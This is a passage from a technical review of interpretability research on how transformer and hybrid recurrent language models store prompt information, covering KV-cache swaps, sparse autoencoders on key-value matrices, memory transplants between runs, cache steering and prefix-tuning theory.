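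Even the difference in rotation may partly reflect the size of the vectors. A change of length 1 at right angles to a vector turns it by 45 degrees if the vector has length 1, but by only about 6 degrees if it has length 10. Keys in many models contain very large entries that values lack, so an update of the same size would turn a key less than a value.

The totals also don't show how many individual answers changed. With swapped keys, Llama 3.1 8B gave only eight fewer correct answers, but 42 answers went from right to wrong and 34 from wrong to right. Some of these changes may be random variation, which a second run with the original keys would have measured. Diaz found that more answers were correct both times than chance would predict. But this would also happen if some questions were easy to guess without the records, whatever the swap did to the cache.

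Accuracy was low throughout. Each question had five options, so guessing would give 40 correct answers. Diaz says the caches had received only a fraction of the training used for the best ones in the original work. He did not try the opposite swap, replacing the values and keeping the keys. If the values hold the document's information, that swap should remove the benefit of the cache.

Caches that start from random vectors train poorly. Diaz attributes this to having to learn a routing structure and compress the document at the same time. But in these runs the keys and the values both started from random vectors, so the values could equally be the cause.

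*Cartridges at Scale* (Hardalov, Iglesias and de Gispert, 2026) shows that keys cannot be entirely interchangeable if a model is to choose between documents. If two caches had identical keys, a head would give corresponding entries equal weight and return the average of the two caches' outputs. Hardalov and colleagues trained a separate cache for each of 20 patients. When they trained the caches in isolation, accuracy was 73.6% with only the right cache loaded and 26.0% with all 20. When they sometimes included other patients' caches during training, the figures rose to 79.0% and 77.8%. Eyuboglu and colleagues had reported that separately trained caches could work together, but this evidently does not hold for larger collections.

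Hardalov and colleagues also started each cache from its own document instead of an arbitrary text. This more than halved the initial loss and reduced the final loss by about 10%, so the starting text does matter. But that text supplies both keys and values, and they did not test the two separately.

A cache should also have little effect on queries unrelated to its document. *Cartridges++* (Laguna, Monteiro and colleagues, 2026) found that trained caches harmed answers to unrelated questions more than the full document did. Eviction methods, which keep original keys and values, did much less harm than trained caches. Attention Matching, which keeps original keys but fits new values and weights, was in between. Keeping the original keys may help to limit the effect on unrelated queries, but these methods differ in too many other ways to be sure. Much of the problem seems to come from the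 training data, because making just 1% of it unrelated to the document substantially reduced the harm.

The evidence that keys and values have different roles is therefore stronger in ordinary runs than in trained caches. In ordinary runs, exchanging labels changed the attention scores and exchanging binding IDs changed the answers. The starting text could explain most of Diaz's result with trained caches. Diaz suggests training caches with frozen keys, mainly to save computation. This would also be a fairer test of the two roles, especially alongside caches with frozen values. If training the values alone worked as well as training both, and training the keys alone did not, the document's content would have to be in the values.

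## Reading and editing the key-value matrix

Diaz could swap the keys of a cache and keep its values because a KV cache stores the two separately. A linearised head multiplies each key by its value and adds the results into a single matrix, so it has no separate keys and values to swap. To find out what such a head has stored, a researcher has to read the matrix, edit it, or replace it with the matrix from another text. Chen and colleagues recommended studying the matrix but offered no method. Several methods have appeared since, most of them in 2026.

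### Why a matrix needs its own methods

Most interpretability methods analyse vectors. One could apply them to a matrix by writing its entries in a single row, so that [[2, 0], [0, 3]] becomes (2, 0, 0, 3), but this ignores how the head writes to and reads from the matrix.

Each token adds an outer product to the matrix, and every row of that product is a multiple of the token's value vector. For example, a token with key (1, 0) and value (0, 1) could add [[0, 1], [0, 0]]. No single token could add [[1, 0], [0, 1]], because the rows of that matrix point in different directions. Flattening each matrix into a list of four numbers would hide this difference.

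Later tokens read the matrix with a query. The query (1, 0) returns the first row, so changing the second row does not affect the result. A useful unit for describing the matrix therefore has a key part, which determines which queries retrieve it, and a value part, which determines what those queries return.

### A dictionary of writes

In *WriteSAE*, Young (2026) built a sparse autoencoder from units of this kind. This kind of network, which Kamath and colleagues applied to the residual stream, approximates its input as a sum of a few patterns, called atoms, from a learned dictionary. The encoder calculates a coefficient for every atom and keeps only the largest, 32 in this case. The decoder multiplies each selected atom by its coefficient and adds the results. Training makes this sum as close as possible to the input.

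WriteSAE takes as input a head's key-value matrix minus the average matrix, and each atom is an outer product of a key part and a value part. For a 128-by-128 matrix, an atom then has 256 numbers instead of the 16,384 in an unrestricted one. Young trained separate dictionaries for individual heads in the gated DeltaNet layers of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small hybrid model, using 5,000 passages of web text. The most closely studied dictionary, for one head in layer 9, had 2,048 atoms, of which 316 were active on held-out text. One atom responded to punctuation next to the numbers in lists, and another to fragments of names that had just appeared.

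An atom can help to reconstruct the matrix without corresponding to anything the model does. Young therefore tested whether atoms could replace the model's own writes. At a token where the dictionary was active, Young removed the token's write to the matrix and inserted the atom with the largest coefficient, multiplied by that coefficient. The model then continued as usual. Young compared this with two controls: deleting the write without replacing it, and replacing it with a random atom multiplied by the same coefficient.

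The table shows how far each change moved the model's next-token probabilities from the original ones, measured by median KL divergence. A divergence of zero means the probabilities did not change. The last column shows how often the learned atom moved them less than deletion did.

| Model and layer | Learned atom | Write deleted | Random atom | Atom beats deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, layer 1 | 2.07 | 2.82 | 3.58 | 93.9% |
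| Qwen3.5-0.8B, layer 9 | 0.40 | 1.09 | 2.02 | 91.2% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, layer 17 | 1.82 | 2.58 | 3.43 | 92.3% |
| Mamba-2 370M, layer 24 | 0.97 | 1.62 | 2.32 | 88.1% |

In the Qwen model, the learned atom beat deletion at 92.4% of the 4,851 positions. The average across all active heads in layer 9 was 89.3%, so the result does not depend on picking a favourable head.

Doing less damage than deletion is an easy test to pass, however, because even an atom that points only roughly in the right direction is better than nothing. In layers 1 and 17, the median damage with the learned atom was still more than 70% of the damage from deletion. In layer 9, the typical atom changed the model's most likely next token about 40% of the time, compared with 63% to 70% for deletion. Doing less damage than the random atom is even easier, because the random atom did more damage than deletion.

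A better comparison is with a sparse autoencoder that ignores the matrix structure during training. Young trained one on flattened matrices, took the best single outer product from each reconstruction, and used it as the replacement. In the Qwen model, this beat deletion 91.36% of the time, against 91.25% for WriteSAE. In an earlier test on Mamba-2, WriteSAE did better, at 82.9% against 76.3%. Restricting atoms to outer products did not make them better replacements in the main test, though it may make them easier to interpret.

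The replacement test also failed in several places. At the site Young tested in the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5, atoms beat deletion only 48% of the time, no better than chance, although this dictionary reconstructed its matrices more accurately than the one for the smaller model. Evidently, a dictionary can reconstruct a matrix well without identifying the writes that produced it. Atoms beat deletion 45.3% of the time in RWKV-7, another recurrent model, and 48.3% of the time in a DeltaNet model without forget gates. Young attributes the DeltaNet result to the fact that nothing in its matrix fades, so an atom learns the average direction of everything written so far instead of what the current token writes.

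The atoms also depend on the training run. When Young repeated the training with different random starting values, fewer than 1% of the atoms had a close counterpart in the other run, so a researcher who finds an atom for proper names cannot assume it is one of the model's own units of memory.

### Predicting the effect of an edit

Because the head reads its matrix by a simple rule, Young could also derive a formula for how an edit changes the model's prediction. Suppose someone adds the outer product of a key part p and a value part c to the matrix. The logit of a given token then changes by approximately

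Δlogit ≈ G (p·q)(c·u)

The three factors follow the edit from the matrix to the output:

- G is the product of the forget gates of all the tokens between the edit and the moment of reading. It measures how much of the edit is left.
- p·q is the match between the edit's key part and the current query q.
- c·u is the match between the edit's value part and u, the token's output embedding, which the model uses to convert its final vector into that token's logit.

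Only the gates appear in G because later tokens write the same things to this matrix with or without the edit, so their contributions cancel when one compares the two runs. (The paper's equations write each token's contribution as kvᵀ but read the matrix as if it were vkᵀ. The formula is correct if the query meets the key part, as here.)

In the running example, let Anna's key be (1, 0). An edit that stores the value (0, 1) under this key adds [[0, 1], [0, 0]] to the matrix. Two more tokens follow, with forget gates of 0.9 and 0.8, so G = 0.72. The next query is (0.5, 1). Its dot product with Anna's key is 0.5, so the edit changes the head's output by 0.72 × 0.5 × (0, 1) = (0, 0.36). If the output embedding of "Oslo" is (1, 2), its logit rises by 0.72. If the output embedding of "Rome" is (2, 0), its logit does not change.

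The formula leaves out two things. In a model that uses the delta rule, a later token with Anna's key can overwrite part of the edit, or all of it if the token writes at full strength. The layers above can also transform the head's output before it reaches the logits.

Young reports that the formula accounts for 98% of the variation in the measured changes in layer 9 (median R² of 0.98). Young states in the main text that the formula has no fitted parameters, but reports in the appendix that G was fitted numerically, with a separate value for every combination of prompt, atom and token. With G fitted this way, a high R² may show little more than that the effect grows in proportion to the size of the edit. In a test of 2,000 single edits, the formula predicted the direction of the change correctly 84.6% of the time but predicted its size poorly, with a correlation of 0.16. On Mamba-2 and the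 larger Qwen model, it was less accurate than always predicting the average change.

### Steering through the matrix

A correct direction can be enough to steer a model. Young used the formula to choose an edit that should promote a target token, wrote it at three consecutive positions with three times the strength of the model's own writes, and let the model generate 20 tokens. Target tokens that the model had initially ranked between 100th and 1,000th appeared in 100% of these continuations, compared with 33.3% without the edit.

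The method worked for only this group of target tokens, out of four. The tokens in the other three groups started much further down the ranking, and none appeared. The test used only eight target tokens, so the 100% apparently comes from just two. The same edit had no effect in Mamba-2. The edits came from the model's output weights and used no learned atoms, so their success is not evidence that the atoms are meaningful.

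Two other experiments did use atoms, with modest results. Removing one atom's contribution in the 0.8-billion-parameter model lowered the probability of the token it promoted most by about 11%, but that token already ranked around 68,000th. In the 4-billion-parameter model, Young amplified atoms that were most active at the ends of sentences, and the number of line breaks per 400 tokens fell from 16.8 to 11.2. Amplifying random atoms at twice the dose raised it to 19.0. A similar attempt to influence proper names at another site failed because no atom there clearly distinguished names from other words.

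These experiments show that the contents of one head's matrix can influence the output, but not where the model stores a particular fact from its prompt, because no test required the model to retain a fact.

### Directions that are the same for every text

Singular vectors split a matrix into outer products ordered by strength, so they can be used to read it without training a dictionary. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SinkState*, found that the strongest directions carry little information about the text. They ran three hybrid models on books and on sequences of random tokens, each 64,000 tokens long. In the linear-attention layers, a single direction usually accounted for 39% to 74% of the total squared size of the queries, keys or values on books. On random tokens, the share was higher, at 72% to 90%. The leading directions also stayed much the same from the beginning of a sequence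 to the end.

As a result, between 2 and 15 components out of up to 128 made up 99% of a typical matrix. Jiang and colleagues use this to compress the matrices while the model runs, which reduces their peak memory use by a factor of up to 2.6 without losing accuracy.

This finding means that the strongest component of a head's matrix can mislead researchers trying to interpret it. Suppose a head adds 50 to the upper left entry of its matrix for every text. The two-token prompt then leaves [[52, 0], [0, 3]]. The strongest component, [[52, 0], [0, 0]], makes up 99.7% of the matrix by squared size but contains nothing about the second token. Researchers should therefore compare matrices from different texts, or subtract an average matrix first, as Young did.

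The rank of a matrix is no better a guide to which heads matter. Sun and colleagues divided the linear-attention heads of Qwen3-Next into high-rank and low-rank groups and described the high-rank heads as largely redundant. In the ordinary version of the model, removing the high-rank heads lowered accuracy at finding a fact hidden in a long text only from 93.8% to 90.6%, while removing the low-rank heads lowered it to 46.9%. But in the version trained to reason at length, removing the high-rank heads lowered accuracy from 90.6% to 62.5%. All these scores are multiples of 1/32, which suggests that each test had only 32 items, so the drop from 93.8% to 90.6% may be a difference of one answer.

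### Swapping memories in hybrid models

Exchanging whole memories gives more direct evidence about context. A hybrid model keeps two records of a prompt, the KV cache in its softmax layers and the recurrent state in its other layers. In *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) let a model read a context, kept only one of the two records, and then asked a question. The contexts contained a small dictionary, a list, an instruction to answer in a certain language, or a persona such as a pirate. The table shows the percentage of correct or suitable answers for two of the nine models.

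| Task | Qwen3.5-4B: both | State only | Cache only | Falcon-H1-34B: both | State only | Cache only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up a word in the dictionary | 100 | 0 | 89 | 100 | 0 | 85 |
| Name the item at a position in the list | 100 | 0 | 98 | 100 | 2 | 96 |
| Answer in the requested language | 97 | 70 | 1 | 96 | 41 | 25 |
| Adopt the persona | 69 | 49 | 14 | 80 | 18 | 33 |

Exact retrieval depended on the KV cache in every model. Language depended mainly on the state, though much less clearly in the largest Falcon model. In the two larger Falcon models, the cache preserved the persona better than the state did.

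Deleting one record creates a situation that did not occur in training, which might itself explain some of the failures. Afendulev and colleagues therefore combined the cache from one context with the state from another. The two contexts differed in their dictionaries and in the language requested. In Qwen3.5-4B, every answer gave the word from the first context in the language of the second. In Falcon-H1-34B, about 71% of answers did.

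The experiments also show that containing information is different from causing a behaviour. With only the cache, Qwen3.5-9B could name the requested language in English 90% of the time, but it almost never answered in that language. The cache therefore contained the instruction but was not enough to make the model follow it. The state might contain some of the dictionary's entries even if the model has learned to look them up only through softmax attention. Recurrent models without softmax layers do recall some such pairs. Trained probes could help settle this, but Afendulev and colleagues left them for future work.

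A probe for a matrix should ideally read it the way the model does. An ordinary linear probe can weight every entry separately, so it may find information that no query can retrieve. A probe closer to the model's own reading multiplies the matrix by a key direction on the left and a value direction on the right. For [[2, 0], [0, 3]], using (1, 0) on both sides gives 2, which measures how strongly the value stored under Anna's key points towards Rome. Some of Young's encoders calculate their coefficients this way.

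The state did preserve a rough impression of the text. After a list of words such as "bed", "pillow" and "dream", Qwen3.5-4B with only its state wrongly identified associated words such as "sleep" as being on the list 87% of the time, and unrelated words 10% of the time. With only the cache, it never made either mistake. Interference would explain this if related words have similar keys, because a query for "sleep" would then retrieve a little from many stored pairs. But Afendulev and colleagues did not measure the keys, and in the 27-billion-parameter model the error rate for associated words was 29% with either the state or the cache alone.

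*Beyond K/V Caches* (2026) explains that gated DeltaNet layers also keep a short history for their convolution, which affects what the next tokens write to the matrix and what they read from it. This complicates any experiment that moves a state from one run to another. Afendulev and colleagues moved the history together with the matrix. In their example of the language task, the context ends with the name of the language, so some of the effect might have come from the convolution history.

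A lot of software also ignores a restored state, without any warning, when the next piece of text has more than one token. The model then behaves as if it had no recurrent memory of the context, which a researcher could easily mistake for a finding. In one model, restoring the state did not change the logits at all until the team fed in the question one token at a time.

### A state that contains the question

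Even if exact retrieval depends on the KV cache, the linear-attention layers determine what the softmax layers look for, as Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026) found in *Who Asks, Who Answers*. They gave hybrid models a dictionary of eight pairs, such as "mango=wood", then asked about one of them. In Qwen3.5-9B, where three linear-attention layers precede each softmax layer, the first softmax layer to retrieve the answer was layer 19.

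The researchers then took two prompts with the same dictionary and different questions. They stopped both runs just before the last token and copied the key-value matrices of layers 16 to 18 from the first run into the second. In 99% of cases, the model then answered the first prompt's question in the second run. Copying the matrices of two earlier groups of layers had no effect. Further tests showed that layers 16 to 18 mainly affect the query in layer 19 and hardly affect its keys.

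This result is compatible with that of Afendulev and colleagues, who swapped the states before feeding in the question. Their states held information only about the context, whereas those of Zeng and colleagues also held information about the question. The matrices in layers 16 to 18 therefore hold the part of the context that identifies which word the question is about, and the KV cache supplies the answer.

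Deleting layers would have been misleading here. Without the linear attention in layers 16 to 18, the share of layer 19's attention that went to the right entry fell from 83% to 6%, yet the model still answered every question correctly because later softmax layers made up for the loss. Deleting the linear attention in the first three layers reduced accuracy to 1%, but replacing those layers with a linear map that processes each token separately restored it to 100%. Such a map has no memory of earlier tokens, so for this task the model did not need anything those layers had stored.

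The operation seems to be similar across architectures. Granite-4.0-H, a family of hybrid models from IBM, uses Mamba-2 layers instead of gated DeltaNet. When Zeng and colleagues removed the corresponding layers from the 1-billion-parameter Granite model, its accuracy fell to 1%. When they substituted layers from Qwen3.5-0.8B, connected by fitted linear maps, accuracy rose to 92%.

In larger models, several groups of layers share the task. In the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, exchanging the outputs of any single group did not redirect the answer, but exchanging the outputs of several groups together did so in 98% of cases. Even in the 9-billion-parameter model, transplanting the output of any single layer failed to redirect the answer. A search that tests one layer at a time can therefore find nothing even when linear attention determines the answer.

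### Methods borrowed from transformers

Other studies apply methods developed for transformers to recurrent layers. Wang and colleagues, for example, found function vectors mainly in the softmax layers of two hybrid models. Adding the average outputs of the recurrent heads helped these models only slightly on tasks that test stored knowledge and made them worse on tasks that require understanding a passage.

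This doesn't mean that the recurrent layers held less of the context. The method averages a head's output over many prompts, which can preserve the task they share but removes what differs between them, such as which city Anna is in. Zeng and colleagues instead transferred the output from a single prompt and found that the linear-attention layers had a very large effect. The units of comparison were also unequal. Each layer of Hymba, one of the hybrids, has 25 softmax heads, while the researchers treated its entire Mamba part as one head.

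In causal tracing, another borrowed method, a researcher corrupts the input, restores the original activation at one layer and token at a time, and measures how much of the original answer returns. S and colleagues applied to their compressed cache a version that takes less compute and skips the restoration step, and they acknowledge that it can show only a correlation. In *Locating and editing factual associations in Mamba* (2024), Arnab Sen Sharma, David Atkinson and David Bau extended this kind of analysis to a recurrent model. According to Zeng and colleagues, this study and a later one by Nir Endy and colleagues found where Mamba recalls facts. But the model learned these facts in training and keeps them in its weights, so finding or editing them does not show where it keeps a fact that appears only in its prompt.

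### Editing the cache of a softmax model

The KV cache is easier to edit than a key-value matrix because each token has its own entry. *Knowledge Packs* (2026) describes a way to steer a model by building caches from contrasting texts and using the difference between those caches to edit a new one. Editing both keys and values reduced the coherence of the model's text to 27%, so the method edits only the values. Editing only the middle third of the layers worked as well as editing all of them.

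Keys may still contain the relevant information despite the failure with them. They are rotated according to their position, so a difference calculated at one position may not fit another. Positions also matter when joining caches. When *Knowledge Packs* joined two separately built caches without correcting the positions, accuracy on 200 two-step questions fell from 84.0% to 78.0%.

The success with values doesn't show where the model normally keeps its instructions, either. Suppose one adds the same vector s to every value in a cache. The output of a softmax head then shifts by s times the share of attention that goes to the cached tokens, whichever of them it attends to. The same edit to a linearised head changes its matrix from S to

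Σⱼ φ(kⱼ)(vⱼ + s)ᵀ = S + z sᵀ

where z is the normaliser's sum of keys. With a positive feature map, every query retrieves some of this addition, and once the head divides by the normaliser, the output shifts by exactly s. One could have had the same effect by adding s to the head's output and leaving the memory alone.

Changing only certain tokens is more selective, because the effect then depends on whether a query matches their keys. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) edits the keys and values of specific tokens once, before the model answers, to make it reason in a structured way.

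## Trained matrices, scaling terms and small networks in place of the bias

Chen and colleagues replaced a prompt with a constant matrix added to each head, and wondered whether scaling terms or small neural networks might work better. Models already contain several kinds of biases and scaling effects, and other researchers have since added trained matrices and networks. Many of these additions help a model, but few provide evidence about where it keeps a prompt, because most are trained on task data, not to reproduce the effect of a particular text.

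### Biases that models already have

Many transformers add a trained constant vector, called a bias, to every query, key and value. Chen and colleagues cite *Role of Bias Terms in Dot-Product Attention* (Namazifar, Hazarika and Hakkani-Tür, 2023) for the claim that these biases have a limited effect on performance, but that paper found this for only one of the three.

A key bias b changes each raw score from q·k to q·k + q·b. The extra term is the same for every token, so the softmax cancels it, as *Multi-Head Attention* (2020) had already shown. A value bias always moves the output by b, because the normalised scores add up to one. A query bias adds b·k to each score. This term differs from token to token, so it draws attention towards some tokens whatever the query is.

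Namazifar and colleagues replaced each kind of bias in RoBERTa-large with random numbers between −5 and 5. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Task | Original | Random key biases | Random query biases | Random value biases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | 96.4 | 96.4 | 70.1 | 49.1 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 90.6 | 90.6 | 41.0 | 31.8 |
| Whether two questions mean the same | 92.1 | 92.1 | 64.3 | 36.8 |

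Random numbers of this size could do harm even where the trained biases contribute little. Setting the biases to zero is a fairer test, but the team reported only how this changed the final hidden vectors. In RoBERTa-base, removing the query or value biases changed at least one component of these vectors by more than 1, while removing the key biases changed none by more than 0.0001.

None of these biases can stand in for a prompt in linearised attention. With φ as the identity and no normaliser, key and value biases b_K and b_V turn the key-value matrix S of an n-token input into

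S + b_K (Σⱼ vⱼ)ᵀ + (Σⱼ kⱼ) b_Vᵀ + n b_K b_Vᵀ

All three extra terms depend on the input, even if only on its length, and are zero before the first token. By contrast, a prompt's matrix is present from the start and doesn't change.

Softmax models do develop something closer to a constant bias during training, by a roundabout route. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found a handful of enormous numbers in the residual stream. In LLaMA2-7B, a short sentence produces about 40,000 numbers per layer, of which at most four are massive. The largest is around 10,000 times the median. They occur at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. (The large entries that Jin and colleagues disrupted are a different phenomenon, in the queries and keys.)

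Setting these few numbers to zero in the layer where they first appear reduced average accuracy on five standard tests from 69.0% to 36.8%. Setting them to their average over 100 texts left it at 68.9%. The model therefore depends on them, but they do not store information about the particular text. In later layers, most attention goes to the tokens that carry them, and the values of those tokens add nearly the same vector to the output at every position. The pattern is also similar across inputs.

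Sun and colleagues then trained a GPT-2 model in which each head had its own extra key k′ and value v′, present in every text. The massive activations disappeared, and the model performed as well as before. They tested this only on a small GPT-2. In a linearised head, such a pair would add the constant φ(k′)v′ᵀ, a rank-one context bias, to the key-value matrix. This bias has the form that Chen and colleagues proposed, but it is the same for every text, so it can't hold information from any particular prompt.

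### How a prompt scales the input

A prompt in a softmax head already has a scaling effect. For a given query, let Z be the sum of the exponentiated scores of the prompt's tokens and Z_x the same sum for the input's tokens. Let o_p and o_x be the outputs the head would give if it could attend only to the prompt or only to the input. The numerator of the full output is Z o_p + Z_x o_x and the divisor is Z + Z_x, so

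o = (1 − λ) o_x + λ o_p, with λ = Z / (Z + Z_x)

Suppose the prompt's total weight is 30 and the input's is 10. Then λ is 0.75, and the input's share of the output is one quarter. If o_x is (4, 0) and o_p is (0, 4), the head returns (1, 3). For another query, the weights might be 10 and 30, and the input's share would be three quarters. The prompt therefore adds a vector and also shrinks the input's contribution by a factor that depends on the query.

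A linearised head with a normaliser obeys the same formula. Without a normaliser, the prompt's contribution is added without shrinking the rest of the output. A scaling term alone could imitate the factor 1 − λ, but it could not supply o_p.

Scaling terms can also act on single tokens. *Exploiting Biases in Attention for Transformers* (2026) computes a number s from each token's vector and adds it to that token's raw score for every query. The softmax's exponential turns this into a factor of eˢ on the token's weight before normalisation. During training, s comes to approximate the average raw score the token receives, more closely in deeper layers. An ordinary query bias b already does something similar, since it adds b·k to the score, and the key k is also computed from the token's vector alone. Such per-token terms can only strengthen or weaken what the head has already stored.

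The formula helps to explain what happens with very long and very short prompts. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, proved that when a prompt made of ordinary text is much longer than the task, a transformer will with high probability give the same answer to every query that has the same length and the same last token. This is expected as λ approaches 1, because the other input tokens drop out of the weighted average, leaving only the last token, which supplies the query, and its position. Prompts much shorter than the task make little difference. Prompts whose length grows in proportion to the task avoid both problems.

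These theorems describe typical cases in the limit, and sharp attention can delay the effect for a long time. If 10,000 prompt tokens each have a raw score of 0 and a single input token has a score of 12, the prompt gets only about 6% of the attention.

### Does the limit bind deep models?

The factor 1 − λ is the same for every input token, so if one token gets twice as much attention as another, it still does with a prompt in front, although both get less. Aleksandar Petrov, Philip Torr and Adel Bibi described this limit in 2023 while studying prefix-tuning, a method introduced in *Prefix-Tuning* (2021) that freezes a model and trains a few vectors, the prefix, to precede the input in every layer. Within one layer, a prefix leaves the relative attention between input tokens unchanged and can only pull the output towards a combination of its own values, so p prefix vectors can move the output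 in at most p directions.

In one experiment, a transformer with a single layer and a single head learned to sort digits in ascending order. Full fine-tuning then taught it to sort in descending order with 85% accuracy. Prefix-tuning reached 0%, because the task required the head to look at the largest digits first. However, when a model had already learned several tasks, a prefix could reliably select one of them.

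The limit also applies to ordinary prompts and to the context bias, which does not change the score between any two input tokens. It does not hold in the same form in later layers, where a prefix can change the input's queries and keys. Petrov, Torr and Bibi accepted this but argued that these changes are still far more restricted than those of full fine-tuning.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), several of whom also worked on the exact conversion, disputed in *PrefixMemory-Tuning* that this explains why prefix-tuning does badly on current models. They displayed the final-layer attention of a prefix-tuned LLaMA2-7B-Chat without the prefix, rescaling the rest, and found that the pattern over the input had changed considerably. They also compared the hidden vectors of tuned and untuned versions of Qwen2.5-3B, using a similarity measure on which 1 means no difference. Prefix-tuning with 32 vectors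 scored 0.82, and LoRA, a widely used method that trains a low-rank change to the weight matrices, scored 0.998.

The two positions conflict less than the dispute suggests. The attention maps come from only one example per dataset, but they support a claim no one denied, that a prefix can alter attention in a deep model. To learn a new task, a prefix must produce the particular pattern the task needs, and a large change in attention doesn't show that it can. If a prefix's changes were hard to control, we would expect it to disturb the model a great deal and still perform poorly.

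Other theoretical results show both what prompts and prefixes can do and where they fall short. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024), in *Prompting a pretrained transformer can be a universal approximator*, also showed that a prefix can in principle make a frozen transformer approximate a very wide range of functions. According to the review *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures; How Much Attention Is Enough?* (2025), one attention head is enough, with a depth that grows in proportion to the sequence length. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) constructs a dataset that a single-layer transformer cannot learn from a trained prompt. Its two examples share a token, which ties their outputs together. Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, treat a prompt as evidence that a model uses to update its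 expectations from pretraining, and conclude that some target tasks require changing the weights.

Many of the positive results depend on weights chosen for the purpose, which training might never produce. Hsu and Lai (2026) removed this condition in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*. They showed how to calculate a prompt that makes a single softmax layer with random, untrained weights approximate any reasonably smooth function f(x).

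Each prompt vector represents one sample point xᵢ and the function's value there. The construction makes the head weight these values by

exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖² / 2h²)

so that nearby samples count most. The parameter h sets how near is near. Dot products can produce these weights because ‖x − xᵢ‖² = ‖x‖² − 2x·xᵢ + ‖xᵢ‖². The first term is the same for all samples and cancels in the softmax, and the rest is linear in x. The query token also attends to itself, which would spoil the average, so the construction raises the scores of all the prompt vectors until the token's own share is negligible.

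Hsu and Lai set λ close to 1, so the input contributes almost nothing but a query, and all the content comes from the prompt's keys and values. This does not contradict the 2023 limit, because an input of one token has no relative attention to change. The prompt acts as a lookup table, which can get long. For a function on a four-dimensional domain with the highest degree of smoothness they consider, halving the error bound takes about eight times as many vectors, and the vectors must also grow.

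### A trained matrix outside the softmax

Wang and colleagues attribute the weakness of prefix-tuning to a different problem. The prefix and the input share one softmax, so a stronger prefix reduces the attention weight on the input, and a long input reduces the weight on the prefix. Their method, PrefixMemory-Tuning, takes the prefix out of the softmax and turns it into a trained matrix.

The derivation begins with the formula for λ above. Their own version of it contains a slip. They divide each prefix vector's exponentiated score by the total for the prefix alone, so the prefix's weights always add up to 1 and the input's share is always zero. The divisor should also include the input's tokens. With weights of 30 and 10, the printed formula gives λ = 1 instead of 0.75. The error does not affect the method, which goes on to discard these weights in four steps:

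1. It replaces λ, which depends on the query, with a constant.
2. It approximates the prefix's output o_p with a feature map, as φ(q)ᵀb_KV / (φ(q)·b_D). These are the two biases that Chen and colleagues used for GPT-2.
3. It replaces b_KV with a freely trainable matrix M, and b_D with a trainable vector.
4. It drops the trainable vector, and with it the division, and lets training absorb the constant.

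The result is

oᵢᵀ = (softmax attention to the input)ᵢᵀ + φ(qᵢ)ᵀ M

After these steps, the new term no longer approximates a prefix in the original softmax head. The formula behaves like linear attention towards the prompt and softmax attention towards the input. In the two-token example, the prompt's matrix is [[2, 0], [0, 3]], and the input is a token with query (1, 0), key (1, 1) and value (1, 1). With φ as the identity and M set to the prompt's matrix, the head returns (1, 1) + (2, 0) = (3, 1). Without the scaling by √d, a softmax head that reads both the prompt and the input returns about (1.27, 0.89).

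Wang and colleagues compared the method with prefix-tuning, full fine-tuning, LoRA, and LoRA+, a variant that trains LoRA's two matrices at different speeds. The tasks were naming the emotion in an online comment, assigning an encyclopedia entry to a category, and answering multiple-choice questions about dates. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Task and model | Matrix M | LoRA | LoRA+ | Full fine-tuning | Prefix-tuning |
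|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotions, LLaMA2-7B | 45.2 | 36.2 | 39.4 | 32.7 | 5.6 |
| Emotions, Qwen2.5-3B | 37.3 | 26.8 | 32.7 | 37.8 | 21.2 |
| Categories, LLaMA2-7B | 92.7 | 90.1 | 91.9 | 92.6 | 61.3 |
| Categories, Qwen2.5-3B | 96.9 | 89.5 | 94.4 | 94.4 | 82.0 |
| Dates, LLaMA2-7B | 71.2 | 67.4 | 67.8 | 38.8 | 21.3 |
| Dates, Qwen2.5-3B | 76.6 | 61.4 | 74.2 | 67.4 | 52.0 |

On average, the matrix beat prefix-tuning by 29.4 points and LoRA by 8.1, but LoRA+ by only 3.3. The training sets had just one example per answer category, which gave 28, 14 and 6 examples for the three tasks. That may explain why full fine-tuning, which has the most freedom to overfit, did so badly on some of them. The description of the experiment gives LoRA a rank of 64, but the LoRA figures match those listed elsewhere for rank 32. At rank 32, LoRA and the matrix have almost the same number of trainable parameters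 in LLaMA2-7B, about 17 million, which makes the comparison fairer than the description implies.

The matrix also did better than LoRA in larger experiments. The team trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematical model on 50,000 critiques of solutions. The matrix reached 60.0% accuracy on the AMC 2023 competition problems and 62.5% on the Minerva-Math problems, compared with 47.5% and 23.9% for LoRA. The gap on Minerva-Math is surprisingly large, because with 10,000 critiques the matrix had scored only 25.7% there, while its AMC score was already 60.0%.

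The method differs from prefix-tuning in two ways. It takes the prefix out of the softmax, and it replaces 32 vectors with a full matrix that can move the output in many more directions. Comparing the two methods therefore does not isolate the effect of competition inside the softmax. Wang and colleagues confirmed that the method's changes to the output are spread over more directions than those of a prefix, which could account for the improvement even if sharing a softmax did no harm. Training a prefix of 32 vectors with its own softmax would help to separate the two effects.

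The method's success also doesn't support the claim that prompts are stored in a key-value matrix. Gradient descent trains M to improve the answers, without using a prompt, and it would probably find useful values wherever it had parameters to adjust. LoRA learns these tasks too, by changing ordinary weights, but that doesn't imply that a model keeps its prompt in those weights.

Even if M started out as a prompt's matrix, training would not have to preserve it. Suppose a task only produces queries of the form (c, 0). The matrices [[2, 0], [0, 3]] and [[2, 0], [5, 7]] then give the same outputs, so both fit the task data equally well. A better test would train M to reproduce the outputs of a model that has read a particular prompt, then compare it with the same number of parameters trained for this elsewhere in the model. If M did clearly better on prompts full of facts, it would be a good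 place to store facts, but the model itself might not store them that way. Testing that would require comparing M with the matrix formed from the prompt, and a softmax model has no such matrix.

### Tuned initial states

A trained matrix fits more naturally into a recurrent model, because one can train the initial state S₀ as a parameter while everything else stays frozen. Users of RWKV, a family of recurrent models, call this state tuning. In a model without decay, state tuning amounts to training a context bias.

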